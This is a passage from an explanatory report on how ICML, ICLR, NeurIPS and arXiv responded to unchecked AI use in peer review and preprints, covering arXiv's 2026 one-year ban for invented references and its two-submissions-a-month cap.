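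Nihar Shah, who helped invent the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, defended it to The Transmitter as "viable and feasible". He and the other organisers had argued in March that strong action would remind people to protect their trust in one another. They also thanked the reviewers who wrote to accept responsibility. These messages are the best sign that the penalty changed anyone's attitude, but the organisers didn't say how many they received.

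Other conferences chose different methods. ICLR let reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it, and threatened to punish false claims. It also used AI detectors to flag suspicious reviews for area chairs to examine. Pangram judged 21% of ICLR's 75,800 reviews to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). About half of the reviews Pangram tested under ICML's conservative policy also showed signs of AI, so a ban may reduce AI use less than organisers hope. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view, and its reviewers must promise not to write their reviews with AI. NeurIPS says it may reject their own submissions to that track if they break this promise.

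It is too early to say whether violations have fallen. Most of ICML's reviewers had finished their first reviews before the organisers announced the rejections, so the survey and Pangram's figures mainly describe behaviour before the punishment. If fewer reviews are flagged at the next conference, reviewers may have stopped using LLMs, or they may have learned to delete the phrases. Several survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get round it. If they are right, violators will be less likely to be caught, which will remove much of the deterrent.

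Survey respondents disagreed about what should replace the policy. Some thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, since reviewers would stretch any exception. Others said that rules nobody can enforce punish honest reviewers, and that conferences should judge the review itself, not how it was written. A third suggestion was for conferences to provide their own LLM and log its use. NeurIPS is testing part of this idea in 2026 by assigning volunteers to review without AI, with free use of an LLM, or with more structured assistance.

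## arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI text, 2026

On 14 May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if they carelessly left proof of AI use in their papers. It has not published the number of bans. From 1 October it also limited everyone to two submissions a month, but that month's total still rose to 42,152, a record at the time.

### What a banned researcher loses

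Conferences take months to judge papers and reject most of them, while arXiv makes most papers public within days. The Next Web notes that machine learning researchers read, cite and build on arXiv papers long before formal publication, which some papers never reach. VAR had been public for eight months when it won its NeurIPS prize. If an author has to wait that long, a rival may post the same idea first.

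Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that in computer science and AI a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status. Banned authors can still submit to conferences or put papers on their own websites, but few colleagues look for new work there.

### The announcement

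Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban on X. He wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a language model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media quoted his examples: references to works that don't exist, a chatbot's offer to change a summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers.

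A program flags suspect submissions, and readers can complain about papers that got past it, according to CERN Courier (2026). The Next Web reports that when moderators find evidence of unchecked AI text, the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and that the author can appeal.

Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year ban ends. Dietterich wrote that arXiv would then take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted them, and Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent. But in July Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that arXiv would impose the requirement "in a number of cases" and would typically lift it after three peer-reviewed papers. An author whose submissions are accepted one time in four would need about twelve attempts for three acceptances, so even this milder version could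 last for years.

Sigurðsson described the ban as enforcement of an existing policy, under which authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had penalised other breaches of its code of conduct but had only recently standardised the penalty for this one. He said arXiv was publicising the ban as a deterrent. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that Dietterich had posted the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal page of arXiv's site. Researchers who missed the thread and the news reports might not learn of the rule until after they had broken it.

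### How common invented references are

Chatbots invent references because they compose plausible titles and authors from patterns in their training data instead of looking papers up. The most quoted figures come from biomedicine, where a Columbia University team reported a steep rise in invented references in a May 2026 article in *The Lancet*. Tay's summary of the research also includes two studies closer to machine learning.

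| Field | Papers checked | Papers with bad references |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | About 2.5 million open-access papers | 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| AI, machine learning and computer security | 56,381 papers at leading venues, 2020–2025 | 1.07%, or about 1 in 93 |
| Language technology | Papers at three conferences, 2024–2025 | Nearly 300, almost all from 2025 |

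The second row comes from *GhostCite*, which counted "invalid or fabricated" references, a broader category than the biomedical team's, in papers going back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. It therefore doesn't prove that machine learning researchers are three times as careless as biomedical researchers. Some of the bad references must have had causes other than AI. In a survey for the same study, 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. But the share of papers with bad references rose by 81% in 2025, and AI is the most likely cause of that increase.

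The Columbia team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, an average of 1.4 each. Most of the papers had only one or two. At arXiv, a single invented reference could be enough for a ban.

The largest audit combines papers from many fields. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv and three other repositories, and estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, co-wrote the study. The fakes were spread across many papers, but were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

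### What ICLR did with undisclosed AI text

ICLR had faced the same problem the previous autumn, while reviewing papers for its 2026 conference. Its rules let authors use language models if they disclosed it. ICLR announced that it was desk-rejecting papers whose authors had used the models extensively without disclosing it, and that it treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics.

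The organisers ran AI detectors on the submissions, but only to choose which ones area chairs should examine. Because detectors sometimes produce false positives, ICLR would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. An author who hid the use of AI but checked its output carefully would probably have escaped punishment. Suspicious reviews went through the same procedure.

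ICLR had also noticed authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper, and said it was working out severe penalties for this. It promised to report later on the papers and reviewers it had acted against, but gave no totals in its announcement.

An arXiv ban covers everything an author writes for a year, including work that has nothing wrong with it, whereas an ICLR author who was caught lost one paper and could submit a corrected version elsewhere within months.

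### Banning every author

The penalty applies to every listed author, even if only one of them used a chatbot, according to Economist Writing Every Day. Collective punishment is easier to defend here than in ICML's case, because authors can read their own paper but could not supervise a colleague's reviews. Looking up fifty references at a minute each takes less than an hour, and several free programs automate much of the work.

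A professor with fifteen students may sign twenty papers a year, and one bad reference in any of them could stop all fifteen students from posting work with that professor, depending on how strictly arXiv applies the ban. The professor can wait out the ban, but small, early-career teams have the most to lose from a year without preprints, and Yin's findings suggest they will be caught more often.

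arXiv makes two exceptions. It holds co-authors responsible only if they agreed to be on the paper, because otherwise anyone could get a rival banned by adding the rival's name to a bad one. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that people had already listed whole research collaborations as authors without telling them. He said that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution. And if a paper comes from a team of thousands, as some in physics do, arXiv leaves it to the team to find and punish whoever posted it without permission. These are sensible exceptions, though a machine learning paper with ten authors would benefit from neither if all ten had agreed to sign it.

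Some scholars thought a year was too harsh for a first offence. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* mentions two American lawyers whom an appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs citing invented cases. The suspension kept them from working in that court, so it may have hurt more than a ban from a website would, but theirs were repeated offences. The long-lasting institutions Ostrom studied matched penalties to the seriousness of the offence, whereas Dietterich announced the same one-year ban for one fake reference as for a table of placeholder numbers.

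### Can arXiv enforce it?

Richardson thought that arXiv would struggle to apply the ban widely, because its staff must decide each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only some of the offenders, authors will have little reason to check their references. Nagin's findings on crime support this.

arXiv received just over 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about half of them in computer science. If 1.07% of the computer science submissions contained bad references, there would be about 1,900 cases a year. At one hour per case, including appeals, handling them would take roughly one full-time job, which an organisation with paid staff could manage. The number of cases may be much higher, because the rate has been rising and submissions have grown since March. With five authors per paper, 1,900 cases would mean banning up to 9,500 people a year.

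Fake references are hard to find reliably. Tay ran 100 references from two AI literature-search tools through a checking program, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or a word dropped from the title. At that rate, a paper with 50 genuine references would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.93^50). Carefully prepared reference lists would produce fewer false alarms, but a person would still have to check each one before arXiv could call the evidence incontrovertible.

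The ban would be much more effective if a few people were responsible for most of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a large part of the AI slop. Yin's audit, however, found that invented references were spread thinly over many papers. Both could be right, because someone who submits twenty worthless papers a month may have better software for checking references than a hurried student.

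Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure against *paper mills*, companies that sell places on the author lists of ready-made papers. Punishing every author makes sense in such cases, since the buyers put their names to work they hadn't done. But banning a buyer doesn't put the mill out of business, because the mill can sell the next paper to someone else.

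There is no public figure for bans so far. In October 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a later Nature report, wrote that arXiv had banned a batch of authors in May over invented references, but gave no number. Without one, researchers can't judge how likely they are to be caught, and arXiv loses some of the deterrence Dietterich wanted from publicity. arXiv could publish a monthly count without naming anyone.

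### Carelessness and AI use

Researchers can still use AI to draft, edit or analyse their work. arXiv requires them to disclose significant use and check the results, and it bans them only when the paper itself shows that they didn't check. arXiv therefore doesn't have to guess whether AI wrote a sentence, which AI detectors do badly.

Authors can avoid the ban by deleting a chatbot's leftover comments and checking that each reference exists, even if the paper is worthless. Tay notes that a checking program can show that a cited paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI company in Berlin, supported the ban but wondered why arXiv stopped at hallucinations instead of fighting slop in general. Dietterich's comments to Nature suggest an answer, which is that visible mistakes are a sign of hidden ones. He asked what else authors were failing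 to check if they missed such simple things.

Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objected that a researcher banned from arXiv will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason to let them publish on arXiv. His reply is reasonable as far as arXiv's own readers are concerned, but Khalil's objection matters more for science as a whole, because other repositories would have to deal with the same papers.

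### Limits that accuse nobody

The ban came between several rules that apply to everyone in some group, whatever their conduct.

| Date | Rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Survey articles and position papers need prior peer-reviewed acceptance | Everyone who submits them in computer science |
| 21 January 2026 | An established author must endorse a first submission | Newcomers to a subject area |
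| 14 May 2026 | One-year ban | Authors of papers with proof of unchecked AI text |
| 1 October 2026 | Two submissions a month | Everyone |

arXiv's 2025 rule on survey papers shows how a general limit can miss much of the problem it is meant to address. arXiv said it introduced the rule because of AI-written surveys, and Singh (2025) reported that moderators would probably reject any survey without proof of acceptance. The Decoder reported that arXiv had never officially accepted surveys, though moderators had let them in at their discretion. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that, after the rule took effect, a larger share of surveys than of other papers were AI-generated, but AI-generated surveys were outnumbered almost six to one by other AI-generated papers. The rule could also halve the number of papers in the section on computers and society.

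Before the January rule, newcomers needed only an email address from a reputable institution, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An endorsement is harder to get for someone who works alone and knows nobody in the field, however careful they are.

The October cap is the broadest restriction. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many people could submit, and moderators dealt individually with the few who submitted far more than others. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

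Rejected submissions count towards the cap of two, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted, so submitting bad papers uses up the allowance for good ones. Papers that a co-author submits don't count, so telescoper (2026) expected large teams to get round the cap by taking turns to submit. The physicist Victor Galitski made the same point to Nature.

The cap can be enforced without evidence of wrongdoing, so it leads to no appeals about guilt, and reaching it harms nobody's reputation. It does delay honest authors, and Sigurðsson admitted that it had slowed the release of good papers. Avasthi (2026) objected that the supply of volunteer moderators now determines how much science appears each month. Researchers whose AI tools run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi thinks this is still human science. Siddhesh Zádéy of Columbia University thought the cap would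 not hold back research, because writing two papers a month is already a lot of work. Zádéy is probably right about most people for now, but less so about the heads of large groups who submit their students' papers themselves.

A cap also affects different people than a ban. It doesn't stop someone from submitting one paper full of invented references each month, but it makes a researcher with ten sound papers hold back eight of them, even though they have broken no rule on AI.

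### What a record month can show

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. The cap did not immediately bring the total down, but its effect is unclear because nobody knows what the total would have been without it. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.9% a month over the previous two years. At that pace October would have brought about 41,500, which would mean the cap did not reduce submissions. But the monthly total was about 30,000 from March to July and then grew much faster through September. If that faster growth had continued, October would have reached almost 47,000, which would mean the cap prevented more than 4,500 submissions.

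The cap doesn't limit total submissions. At two papers each, 21,076 people could submit all 42,152 papers, and arXiv has many more potential submitters than that. If teammates took turns submitting, the total would also stay the same.

The total also doesn't distinguish slop from good work, which AI speeds up too. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but paulgp found that machine learning papers grew by 18% a year both before and after 2024. The two figures cover different categories, and Avasthi's may include submissions that moderators rejected.

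October's submission total is even less informative about the ban. At the rate *GhostCite* found in AI and related fields, about 450 of October's submissions would have bad references. If the ban had stopped all of them, the total would still have risen from September.

Yin's team could repeat its audit on papers posted since May to see whether the share with invented references has fallen, which would be a fairer test of the ban than any count of submissions. The best measure of the cap is how long papers wait. In late October, moderators were handling about 1,000 submissions a day, and almost 4,000 were still in the queue.
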